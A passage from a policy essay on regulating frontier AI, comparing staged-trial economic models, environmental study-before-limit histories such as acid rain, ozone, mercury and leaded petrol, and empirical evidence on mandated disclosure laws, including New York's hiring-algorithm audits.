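Here b is the benefit of the model to one user, h₀ is the expected harm to society from one more user before the trial, h is that expected harm after the trial, and β is the weight on the future. The numerator has the same form as the value of information. It includes only the cases in which the trial goes well, because the regulator can withdraw the model in the others. The denominator is the net expected harm of exposing one more person during the trial. The trial should be larger when the ratio is higher.

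Taxes do not work well in this model. If the government charges developers for the harm they cause, an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases the AI model anyway. A tax charged in advance would have to be adjusted to each developer's beliefs, which the government cannot observe, and developers would pretend to be more worried than they are to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the best policy has two stages and does not require the regulator to know what the developer believes. The regulator first requires a limited trial when the expected harm is high, and then uses the results to approve the AI model or order its withdrawal.

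This supports more than an evidence-gathering mandate, because the second stage is a limit. Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act makes a company wait for approval before release. With disclosure alone, the optimistic developer could read the trial results, put too little weight on harm to others, and proceed.

Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so their policy resolves a conflict between a regulator and a company but doesn't show which scientists the regulator should trust. Under the same policy, a regulator who shared LeCun's view would allow full release at once, while one who shared Bengio's would require a trial. They also assume that harm grows with the number of users and that a small trial can reveal it. Those assumptions may hold for fraud or manipulation, but a single user could be enough for a biological attack, and a trial of one system would not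 reveal a danger that only later systems pose.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, reached a different conclusion. It found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was sufficient, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. The 2026 version focuses on disagreement between developers and society, and in that model liability fails because optimists discount it. Both conclusions depend on the models' assumptions, and establishing which assumptions hold for AI requires other evidence.

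Reversibility is the easiest assumption for a legislator to check. If nobody can undo a release, Guerreiro and colleagues' policy reduces to a single decision, allowing the model if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm and forbidding it otherwise. A trial among users then doesn't help, because it can't inform any later decision. If a company plans to publish its model's weights, any useful testing has to happen before release.

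## Environmental policies that required study first

Economic models can show when waiting for evidence is worthwhile, but not whether governments act once they have it. The history of pollution policy provides evidence on this question, because lawmakers have often ordered a study before deciding on a limit. This section compares five cases by who controlled the data, whether the study had a deadline, what rule applied in the meantime, whether scientists came to agree, and how long it took to set a limit. In most of them, governments did or paid for the research, whereas an evidence-gathering mandate requires companies to supply the evidence.

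### Acid rain in the United States

By the late 1970s scientists had strong evidence that sulphur dioxide from coal-burning power plants was making rain acidic, and that the rain was acidifying lakes in the north-eastern United States and south-eastern Canada. They did not know how many lakes were affected. In the summer of 1980 Congress created a ten-year research programme, later named the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), and the United States agreed to negotiate an air-pollution treaty with Canada.

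The talks failed in 1982. Riordan, an official of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) who took part in them and managed some of the research, describes them in *Acid Deposition*. The two countries' scientists agreed on the amount of pollution, the cost of controls and the accuracy of their models, but disagreed about how far to generalise from the lakes already studied. Researchers had found fewer than 180 lakes in the north-eastern United States, and fewer than 100 in Canada, with an average pH below 5. The Canadians wanted to extrapolate from these to thousands of unstudied lakes. The Americans refused, because researchers had concentrated on known problem areas and some of the lakes lay near metal smelters.

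The Canadians also proposed a target of 20 kilograms of sulphate per hectare per year, because they had seen no acidic lakes where rain and snow deposited less. The Americans replied that some Scandinavian lakes were acidic at 10 kilograms. They preferred to estimate the number of acidic lakes at several deposition levels and let politicians choose a level.

The American position was scientifically defensible, and it also suited a government that opposed new controls. President Reagan and members of Congress from coal states said that the controls might cost $4 billion a year for up to 20 years, and they asked for more research first. Supporters of controls accepted research on three conditions. Opponents had to show why each gap in knowledge mattered to policy, the research plans had to have a reasonable chance of narrowing the gaps within five to ten years, and Congress had to fund the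 work. Reagan and his allies had at least considered the risk of waiting. According to Riordan, they assumed that widespread damage was unlikely within five to ten years at existing pollution levels.

NAPAP's annual budget rose from $17.4 million in 1983 to $85.6 million in 1987, and the programme cost more than $500 million over the decade. Much of the science was good. A survey that began in 1984 replaced the disputed extrapolation with statistical sampling. It identified about 1,180 acidic lakes in the country's sensitive regions, and researchers concluded that air pollution was the main source of acidity in three quarters of them.

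NAPAP was much worse at reporting. GAO, the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the annual reports arrived 6 to 13 months late and made no policy recommendations because officials considered the science too uncertain. By 1985, NAPAP had spent $6.7 million on broader assessments without issuing one. The interim assessment published in 1987 caused a dispute because its executive summary differed in substance and tone from the scientific chapters. The summary emphasised that lakes, crops and forests were unlikely to change abruptly.

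President George H. W. Bush proposed acid-rain controls in 1989 and signed them in November 1990 as part of the Clean Air Act Amendments. The law required annual sulphur dioxide emissions to fall by about 10 million tons and let power companies trade emission allowances. NAPAP did not publish its final integrated assessment until 1991. Russell, in *NAPAP*, judged the programme's influence on the legislation "virtually nil" and blamed poor assessment, poor communication, and politicians who wanted a law more than a full account of the issues. By contrast, the programme's own history (National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program, 2011) claims that the research of the 1980s "culminated in" the acid-rain law.

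The order of events supports Russell, though "nil" may be too strong, since Congress had heard interim results for years. Opponents of the bills could also cite the findings. Kulp, a former research director of NAPAP, criticised the bills while Congress was still debating them, calling them a "crash effort" to halve emissions. Political changes explain the timing better. Reagan had left office, and George Mitchell of Maine, a state downwind of the pollution, had replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader. Allowance trading also made the cuts look cheaper.

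*Benefit-cost implications of acid rain controls*, a review of the final report, found important gaps in its treatment of the costs and benefits most relevant to policy. In hindsight, one gap was human health, which later became the main reason for stricter sulphur controls. Riordan's list of the programme's priorities covers lakes, forests, emissions and deposition but not health. The political dispute of 1982, which was about lakes, had determined what the scientists studied.

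### Europe's monitoring programme and the sulphur protocols

Norway and Sweden blamed their acidic lakes on sulphur from Britain and the continent, but several of the accused countries were sceptical. The 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution committed members to share information and take part in a monitoring programme called EMEP, but it set no numerical limit on emissions. EMEP measured pollution across Europe and estimated how much of each country's sulphur fell on every other country.

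Six years later, a group of members signed a protocol to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. The 30% figure was a round number that negotiators could agree on and was not based on an estimate of what lakes could tolerate. Britain, Poland and the United States did not sign. West Germany had dropped its opposition in 1982 after reports that its forests were dying. Later research attributed the damage to several causes and did not support the worst predictions.

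The countries that joined more than met the target, cutting their combined emissions by over half. Some would have done so anyway. France, for example, was replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power. A second protocol in 1994 gave each country its own ceiling, based on "critical loads", the highest levels of pollution that an ecosystem can absorb without significant long-term harm. This resembled the target that had divided American and Canadian scientists in 1982. European governments had first agreed on a crude cut, then used the research to decide how much further each country should go.

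### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 required governments to cooperate in research and monitoring but restricted no chemical. The conference that adopted it also called for negotiations on a CFC protocol, to be completed by 1987 if possible.

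Two months later, British scientists reported severe losses of ozone over Antarctica each spring. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, researchers were still flying aircraft through the Antarctic ozone hole to find out whether chlorine from CFCs or unusual winds had caused it. The protocol froze consumption of the main CFCs from 1989 and scheduled cuts of 20% and then 50% by the end of the century.

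Under the Montreal Protocol, the 50% cut in CFCs would take effect unless two thirds of the parties voting, accounting for at least two thirds of the parties' total consumption, decided otherwise. A government that found the evidence weak therefore had to persuade most of the others. From 1990, the parties had to review the controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. They could then tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list without asking every national legislature to ratify a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries moved the date to 1996.

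Casper and colleagues list acid rain and ozone among the cases in which companies used biased science to argue that there was too little evidence to act. Yet countries went from a research treaty on ozone to agreed limits in two and a half years. Industry-sponsored doubt may delay a limit, but it evidently doesn't determine how long the delay lasts.

### Mercury from American power plants

Mercury from coal smoke settles in water, where bacteria convert it into a form that builds up in fish and can damage the developing brain of a child whose mother eats them. The same 1990 law that limited acid rain told the EPA to regulate mercury and 188 other toxic pollutants from most large industrial sources. For power plants, however, the EPA first had to study the risks that would remain after the law's other controls took effect, and it could regulate the plants only if it found regulation "appropriate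 and necessary".

Congress gave the EPA ten years to set standards for the other industries. If the agency missed a deadline by 18 months, the authority that issued a factory's permit had to set limits for that factory. The law had no such fallback for power plants. The power-plant study was due in 1993 and arrived in 1998. A separate study of mercury was due in 1994 and arrived in December 1997.

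Congress then had the National Academy of Sciences examine the evidence on safe doses. In 2000 the academy supported the EPA's figure, and in December of that year the EPA found that regulation was appropriate and necessary. The science of mercury's toxicity was by then fairly well established, but the EPA did not issue its final rule until early 2012. A new administration had reversed the finding in 2005 and adopted a trading scheme, which a federal court struck down in 2008 because the EPA had not followed the required procedure.

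In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the EPA should have considered cost before finding it "appropriate" to regulate power plant emissions. The emission limits stayed in force while the EPA reconsidered, and most plants had already complied or were about to. The agency reaffirmed its finding in 2016, withdrew it in 2020 and restored it in 2023.

The EPA estimated that its mercury rule would cost $9.6 billion a year. It could put a dollar value on only $4 million to $6 million of direct benefits from reducing mercury, but it expected at least $37 billion in other benefits, mainly because the same equipment would remove fine particles. Whether the rule was worth its cost depended heavily on whether those other benefits counted, and more research on mercury could not have settled that. Congress had required a study before regulation without saying what result would be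 enough, so presidents and judges argued for more than two decades about what "appropriate" meant.

### Leaded petrol

Companies started selling petrol containing tetraethyl lead, which improves engine performance, in February 1923. A senior official at the US Public Health Service had earlier opposed a government investigation because it might take a year, and had recommended relying on industry for data. Several workers then died while making or mixing the concentrated additive. Sales stopped in May 1925, and the Surgeon General, who headed the service, called a conference.

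The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) records that the conference asked for a committee of seven independent authorities to report by January 1 if possible, using only public money. The conference endorsed the company's decision to suspend sales in the meantime. The study therefore had a deadline, independent funding and a default that favoured safety, though the suspension was voluntary.

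The researchers examined 252 men in Ohio, where drivers had used leaded petrol for longest. They compared drivers and garage workers who used it with others who didn't, and added 61 workers from plants with a known lead hazard to check that the tests could detect poisoning. Examiners did not know which group a man belonged to. Drivers who used leaded petrol had similar amounts of lead in their bodies to drivers who didn't. Garage workers who handled it showed signs of absorbing slightly more lead than other garage workers, but none had recognisable symptoms. More than 90% of the men from the plants with a known hazard had the blood-cell changes associated with lead, compared with about 12% of the drivers.

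The committee concluded in January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol if states regulated its use. It also recognised the study's main weakness, that most of the men had been exposed for only about two years. Because longer or wider use might cause chronic disease, the committee said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged Congress to fund it.

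Sales resumed, and nobody carried out the research. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Report Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959) called this "regrettable". No state had adopted the proposed regulations either, apparently because the manufacturer had promised to follow them voluntarily. The original limit on lead in petrol was based on commercial practice in 1926, not an assessment of health, and the Public Health Service had no legal power to enforce it. Meanwhile, annual American consumption of tetraethyl lead had risen from 700,000 pounds to a peak of 510 million.

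The 1959 committee met because the manufacturer wanted to raise the limit by a third. It worked for two days, largely from data from the Ethyl Corporation and DuPont, which made the additive. The committee said that the lack of medical data made a conclusive answer impossible, and that some authorities thought people were already close to the tolerable limit. It then accepted the increase and recommended more studies.

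*Ethyl lead gas history* describes how the industry financed sympathetic scientists, who came to control the criteria for judging lead's effects on health. The most influential was Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical consultant, who argued that people naturally absorb some lead and tolerate it below a threshold. The geochemist Clair Patterson made the first effective challenge in 1965, with evidence that modern lead levels were far above natural ones.

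Congress gave the federal government power to regulate fuel additives in 1970, and the EPA ordered gradual reductions in the lead content of petrol in 1973. Ethyl sued, but in 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the rule and accepted that the agency could act on a significant risk without proof of harm. Car makers had meanwhile begun to install catalytic converters, which are ruined by lead, so new cars needed unleaded petrol regardless of the health debate. Between 1976 and 1980, average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 37%, closely following the decline of lead in petrol. The limits had helped produce some of the best evidence for restricting lead, and the EPA used it to justify much stricter limits in 1985.

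### Whether more science deepens disputes

Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, argues that good research often fails to settle political disputes because nature is complex enough for researchers to find sound facts that support several competing positions. Sarewitz calls this an "excess of objectivity". People who disagree about climate policy, for example, can draw on different but legitimate findings about temperatures, extreme weather, economics or land use.

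Scientific disciplines also tend to favour different values. In 2001 two ecologists reported that genes from engineered maize had spread into native varieties in Mexico. Molecular geneticists attacked their laboratory methods, while an ecologist who accepted some of the criticism still thought the finding important. According to Sarewitz, geneticists are trained to control the traits of particular plants and ecologists to notice unplanned effects on whole systems, so the two groups looked for different things in the same paper.

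Sarewitz then attributes uncertainty partly to political conflict. In the 1980s and early 1990s, scientists working for the US Department of Energy estimated that less than a millimetre of water a year flowed through the rock at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site for a nuclear waste store. Outside reviewers pressed the department to dig a tunnel and take samples, which suggested that some water had travelled 300 metres down in under 50 years. A new group of experts estimated the flow at 1 to 30 millimetres a year. The uncertainty grew because more people had begun to study the site. Sarewitz concludes that governments should settle disputes about values openly through politics, then use science to pursue the goals they have chosen.

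The acid-rain case supports much of Sarewitz's argument. American and Canadian scientists accepted most of the same facts but disagreed on points where their governments' interests conflicted. Riordan drew a similar lesson, that the less a public agrees about what to do, the more scientific certainty it demands before acting. But NAPAP's lake survey did answer the question it was designed to answer. More science narrowed the factual dispute but did not cause the political decision, and this supports a weaker claim than the one in Sarewitz's title.

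Ozone is the most obvious counterexample, which Sarewitz discusses in a note. He argues that the science was easier because one group of chemicals caused most of the damage, that diplomats favoured cuts before researchers had resolved the main questions, and that DuPont developed substitutes, which gave companies a reason to support a phase-out. This seems right for the 1987 agreement. The later changes to it fit his advice, because governments had already agreed on a goal when expert panels helped them decide how quickly to reach it.

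Leaded petrol does not fit the argument's main claim, because the problem for 40 years was too little independent research. The Yucca Mountain example explains the lead case better. When one institution supplies most of the data, its estimates can look settled because nobody else is in a position to question them. Disagreement about lead grew when outsiders questioned the estimates, and that was progress. If disclosure laws lead more people to study AI models, disagreement may also widen at first, but that would not prove the laws had failed.

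### What separated action from delay

| Case | Who controlled the data | Deadline for study | Rule in the meantime | Did scientists agree before the limit? | Time from study to limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid rain, United States | Federal agencies | Ten years; final assessment came after the law | No national acid-rain limit | Largely about lakes, less about forests | 10 years to the law |
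| Acid rain, Europe | Governments, through a shared network | None | No shared limit | Mostly about how sulphur travels, not about safe levels | 6 years to the first protocol |
| Ozone | Researchers and agencies in several countries | Protocol due by 1987 if possible | No global limit; some national bans on CFC sprays | Not fully | 2.5 years to the protocol |
| Mercury | The EPA, partly using data it demanded from power companies | 1993 and 1994; both missed by at least three years | No mercury limit for power plants | Largely, by 2000 | 21 years to the final rule |
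| Leaded petrol | A public committee until 1926, then mostly manufacturers | About seven months; nearly met | Sales suspended, then allowed | Only after industry lost control of the research | 47 years to the first federal cuts |

In these cases, scientific agreement was neither necessary nor sufficient for a limit. Governments restricted CFCs before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole, and European countries cut sulphur before anyone had mapped how much ecosystems could tolerate. But the EPA took more than a decade to limit mercury from power plants after the National Academy had endorsed the agency's safe dose.

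Deadlines alone did little. The leaded petrol committee finished within weeks of its target date, but the rush left it with a study too short to detect chronic harm. The EPA missed its mercury deadlines without consequence. Deadlines seem to have worked better when they covered both a report and a decision. The Vienna conference set a target date for negotiating a protocol, and the Montreal Protocol required governments to meet and reconsider its limits on a fixed schedule.

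The default rule probably mattered more. The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments allow an unusually direct comparison, because the same Congress required standards for most industries but only a study for power plants. The EPA had issued most of the other standards by 2004, eight years before the mercury rule. The comparison is imperfect, because the power industry's political influence may explain both the exception and the delay. But the default made that influence more effective, because opponents could hold off mercury limits by prolonging the process.

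The leaded petrol case shows that even a cautious default can fail if it expires too early. Once sales resumed after the first reassuring result, nobody had a duty or a budget to do the follow-up research, and no agency could have acted on the results. A temporary restriction is therefore more useful if the law also specifies who must keep studying the risk and what happens if they don't.

Independent data also made a difference, as did cheap alternatives. Substitutes for CFCs, allowance trading for sulphur emissions and catalytic converters for cars all reduced opposition to limits, but this had little to do with resolving scientific disputes. An evidence-gathering mandate might encourage such alternatives by showing companies where a problem lies, but these cases provide no evidence on whether it would.

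### How far the comparison reaches

Five well-known cases cannot show how often study leads to action. All five ended in limits, so they leave out cases in which researchers found a limit unnecessary or governments never acted. Several explanations also fit each case. The research programmes differ from disclosure duties such as the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of pollution from American factories, and produced data that companies could not easily withhold. Anyone with permission and basic equipment could sample a lake, whereas testing an unreleased AI model requires its developer's cooperation.

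The biggest difference between these cases and AI is speed. Lead, mercury and greenhouse gases accumulate over years or decades, and their basic properties do not change. The tetraethyl lead that the EPA restricted in 1973 was the same compound the committee had studied in 1925, so good early research would still have been useful. Climate scientists could work slowly for the same reason. Sarewitz noted that their standard estimate of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide had stayed at 1.5 to 4.5 °C for more than two decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did not narrow its likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C until 2021.

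Evidence about an AI model goes out of date much sooner. Even on the ozone timetable, the fastest of the five, developers could release several new models between an agreement to study the risk and an agreement to limit it.

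## What field studies of mandated disclosure found

Governments have long required companies to disclose facts about toxic waste, kitchen hygiene and mine accidents, and researchers have tried to measure the effects. This evidence is more relevant to SB 53 than the history of government research programmes, because SB 53 also legally requires companies to disclose information. But researchers have mostly studied whether disclosure improved companies' conduct, and rarely whether it helped a government decide on a limit.

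### Two views of disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, law professors at Chicago and Michigan, argue that mandated disclosure mostly fails. In *The Failure of Mandated Discourse* (2011), they attribute this to the politics that produce the mandates, the incentives of those who must disclose, and above all people's limited ability to use the information they receive. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of their book, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that the book overreaches by ignoring many cases in which disclosure seems to work.

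*The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) mainly criticizes the fine print that consumers never read. Few consumers will read a frontier AI framework either, but researchers, journalists and officials may, and they are better equipped to use it. The political part of the criticism applies more directly to AI, because an easily passed disclosure law can make the problem look settled. Ben-Shahar and Schneider advise policymakers to ask instead which problems need a real regulatory response and what kind would help.

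Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who run a research project on transparency at Harvard, are less pessimistic. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), they analysed 18 policies and agreed that the information disclosed is often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it is meant for. But they also explain the successes as a chain of responses. Suppose a restaurant must post its hygiene grade in the window. A diner sees a C and eats elsewhere. The owner realises the grade is driving customers away and cleans the kitchen to win them back.

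Restaurant grades don't work if diners don't notice them or have nowhere else to eat, or if the owner can't tell why business is down. *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) therefore argues that disclosure works only when the information becomes "embedded" in the everyday decisions of both the people who use it and the companies that disclose it.

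### Pollution, mines and drinking water

The Toxics Release Inventory is probably the best-known disclosure programme. A 1986 law requires American factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the EPA publishes the figures for each plant. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that publicly traded companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. Reported releases fell by nearly half in about a decade.

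It is hard to know how much of this the register caused. Nobody had collected comparable figures before, and all the covered factories started reporting together, so there was no natural comparison group. Other pollution rules also became stricter in those years. The figures are also the companies' own estimates. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared them with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that the readings did not always fall when companies reported large reductions. For lead and nitric acid, the pattern of digits in the reports suggested that companies had not reported accurately.

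Four later studies used comparison groups. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) followed 517 Massachusetts water suppliers before and after a federal law made the larger ones mail customers an annual report on contaminants. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) studied mines whose owners had to start including safety records in their financial reports. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) examined a British greenhouse gas disclosure rule for listed companies, and *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) examined an American one for power plants.

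| Study | Who had to disclose | Comparison group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennear and Olmstead | Larger water suppliers, by post to customers | Smaller suppliers that did not have to mail reports | 30–44% fewer violations; 40–57% fewer of the serious health violations |
| Christensen and colleagues | Mine owners registered with the US financial regulator | Mines with other owners | 11% fewer safety citations; 13% fewer injuries |
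| Downar and colleagues | Companies listed in Britain | Other European companies | About 8% lower emissions |
| Yang and colleagues | US power plants emitting more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year | Plants below the threshold | 7% lower emission rates |

These effects are substantial for rules that forbid nothing. The mines are the most surprising case, because their safety records were already on a government website. Christensen and colleagues concluded that putting the records in financial reports probably worked by drawing investors' attention to them. Doing so also made the mines less productive.

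The power-plant result is partly misleading because companies that also owned plants below the threshold shifted some emissions to those plants, which did not have to report them. An AI developer could respond similarly to SB 53 by training a model just below the computing threshold or by keeping its strongest model for internal use, for which the law requires no transparency report.

Water suppliers also had some control over their results. In a separate 2009 study, Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe found that some Massachusetts suppliers took extra samples when doing so could bring the share of contaminated samples below the legal limit. Part of any improvement in such records may therefore come from extra sampling rather than cleaner water.

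*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a review of case studies in the California Law Review, however, finds that environmental disclosure often fails to change behaviour, and that rules which work through legal consequences are more promising than those which rely on persuasion or market pressure. The mine study is a partial exception, since investors seem to have mattered there. But the mine and water studies both counted violations of standards that officials had already set, so the effect they found was that disclosure made companies follow existing limits more closely. The American state laws on frontier AI set almost no such limits, so similar effects are less likely.

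### The dispute over restaurant grades

For years, the hygiene grade cards that Los Angeles County introduced for restaurants in 1998 were the standard example of disclosure that works. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) reported evidence for every step from customers' choices to public health. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A grade raised revenue by about 5%. Inspection scores also rose by about 5%, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

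The illness result mattered because better scores do not prove that kitchens are cleaner. The Transparency Policy Project, run by Fung, Graham and Weil, reports that the share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003, but that there is some evidence inspectors had become more lenient. The project also cites Daniel Ho of Stanford, who found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

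Sixteen years after the original study, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, argued that the 20% fall "does not hold up". The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the cards were introduced, so hospital admissions were unusually high beforehand and would have fallen anyway. They found the same effect in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading in that period.

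Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader add several technical objections in *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, a summary of the same work. Jin and Leslie had compared food-related illness with other digestive disorders, in Los Angeles and elsewhere, before and after the cards. Ho and his co-authors say the original analysis set up this comparison incorrectly and left out the most common foodborne germ after salmonella. Because a few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions, the end of an outbreak can also easily look like the effect of a policy in a study covering only a few years.

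Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply in the same journal, but conceded that the fall is clear only when compared with central and northern California, and is statistically insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California. One possible explanation is that the Los Angeles rule also improved restaurants in neighbouring counties.

Both sides therefore accept that illness fell across Southern California but disagree about why. The outbreak seems the better explanation, because it has independent support and the alternative requires the cards to have reduced illness about as much in counties that had not introduced them. The cards may still have worked. When Ho and colleagues used designs that avoided false positives, the data were too noisy to detect even a large effect. Their criticism concerns illness, so it mostly does not affect the finding about revenue.

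Economists could not agree on whether disclosure reduced a clearly bad outcome, even with hospital records for a whole state. Measuring whether SB 53 reduces catastrophic risk will be much harder, because the law covers a handful of companies, applies to all of them from the same date, and is meant to prevent an outcome that has not occurred.

Other restaurant studies show more clearly how people use information. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with the review site Yelp, examined the effect of showing San Francisco's hygiene scores where people were already choosing a restaurant. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning.

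*Incomplete Disclosure* found that restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, where displaying a grade was voluntary, posted one after only 58% of inspections. Many of the best restaurants did not post theirs, while those with weaker As and stronger Bs used their grades to stand out, so customers could not infer that a restaurant without a posted grade was dirty. This supports the theoretical argument that voluntary disclosure can leave gaps even when good companies have nothing to hide.

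### Companies and staff who did not report

A mandate produces evidence only if people comply with it. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public registry within a year of completion. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and either on time or late for 64%. The government could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but had never done so by the time of the study.

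The researchers could calculate these rates because sponsors must register a trial before its results are due. Hospital incidents have no such register. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department had reviewers look for signs of harm in Medicare patients' records, then asked the hospitals whether staff had reported each case internally. Staff had not reported 86% of the cases, mostly because they did not think the events were reportable. Much of the under-reporting therefore came from how staff understood the rules, not necessarily from concealment. SB 53 has a similar weakness, since developers must interpret its definition of a reportable deception for themselves.

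### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest precedent for evaluating an AI disclosure mandate. It applies to employers that use software to substantially assist or replace human decisions about hiring and promotion. They must have an independent auditor check the software for racial and gender bias every year, and they must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, according to its *AEDT FAQ*.

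The audits report an impact ratio for each group. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Federal agencies have used a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the software.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, for up to half an hour each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

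The researchers could not conclude from these numbers that lawbreaking was widespread. The law covers only software that heavily influences a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does, so two companies using the same product could reach different conclusions. An employer with no published audit might not use such software, might consider its software outside the law, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

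Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. The largest fine for a continuous violation is $547,500 a year, while publishing signs of discrimination could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit. Several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, although auditors thought many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fail that test. This gap is consistent with selective publication but does not prove it.

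Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. More than half of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers published unfavourable results.

The published audits were often too weak to show whether a tool was biased. Some auditors tested software on randomly generated scores instead of real applicants, and 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question, compared with 28% if they resembled the other applicants. Employers sometimes posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier result.

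The city did little to correct this. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The city relied on complaints to identify violations, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible department. The city has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

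SB 53 gives companies less discretion to exempt themselves, because it applies above a computing threshold, which is more definite than a judgement about how much weight a manager gives to a score. But null compliance could still occur with incident reporting, since outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that files no reports had any incidents to report.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

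Aviation regulators deal with the fear of punishment by separating some reporting from enforcement. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have reported mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes identifying details before sharing a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. People have filed about two million reports.

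The system is good at finding hazards but cannot measure how common they are, because nobody knows how many people don't report. It also relies on having too many pilots for anyone to identify one from an anonymous account. There are so few large AI developers that competitors could probably guess which one had filed a report. A confidential channel for AI might therefore work better for individual engineers than for companies, and better for near misses than for incidents that have already harmed someone.

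### Changing conduct and informing regulators

Almost all of the studies with comparison groups measure conduct, such as emissions, injuries or violations. But *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* argues that a disclosure rule should be judged against its aim. SB 53 could succeed without changing any developer's safety practices if the reports showed legislators that they needed a limit or that a proposed one was unnecessary. It could also make companies more careful without settling anything experts disagree about. An 11% fall in mining citations is evidence about conduct, but almost no evidence about whether disclosure resolves a dispute.

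The Toxics Release Inventory is the best available example of disclosure informing legislators. Its first national figures showed that factories were releasing more than two billion pounds of listed chemicals into the air each year. Supporters of stricter controls cited the total while Congress debated the toxic-pollutant rules in the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments.

How much the figures contributed is uncertain, since the changes in leadership that helped the acid-rain controls pass may have helped these controls too. But the register was easier for legislators to interpret than AI reports are, because they already accepted that the listed chemicals were toxic and could add up the pounds to see the size of the problem. AI reports summarize different companies' risk assessments, which cannot be added up, and experts disagree about what the results mean.

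### How much AI developers disclose

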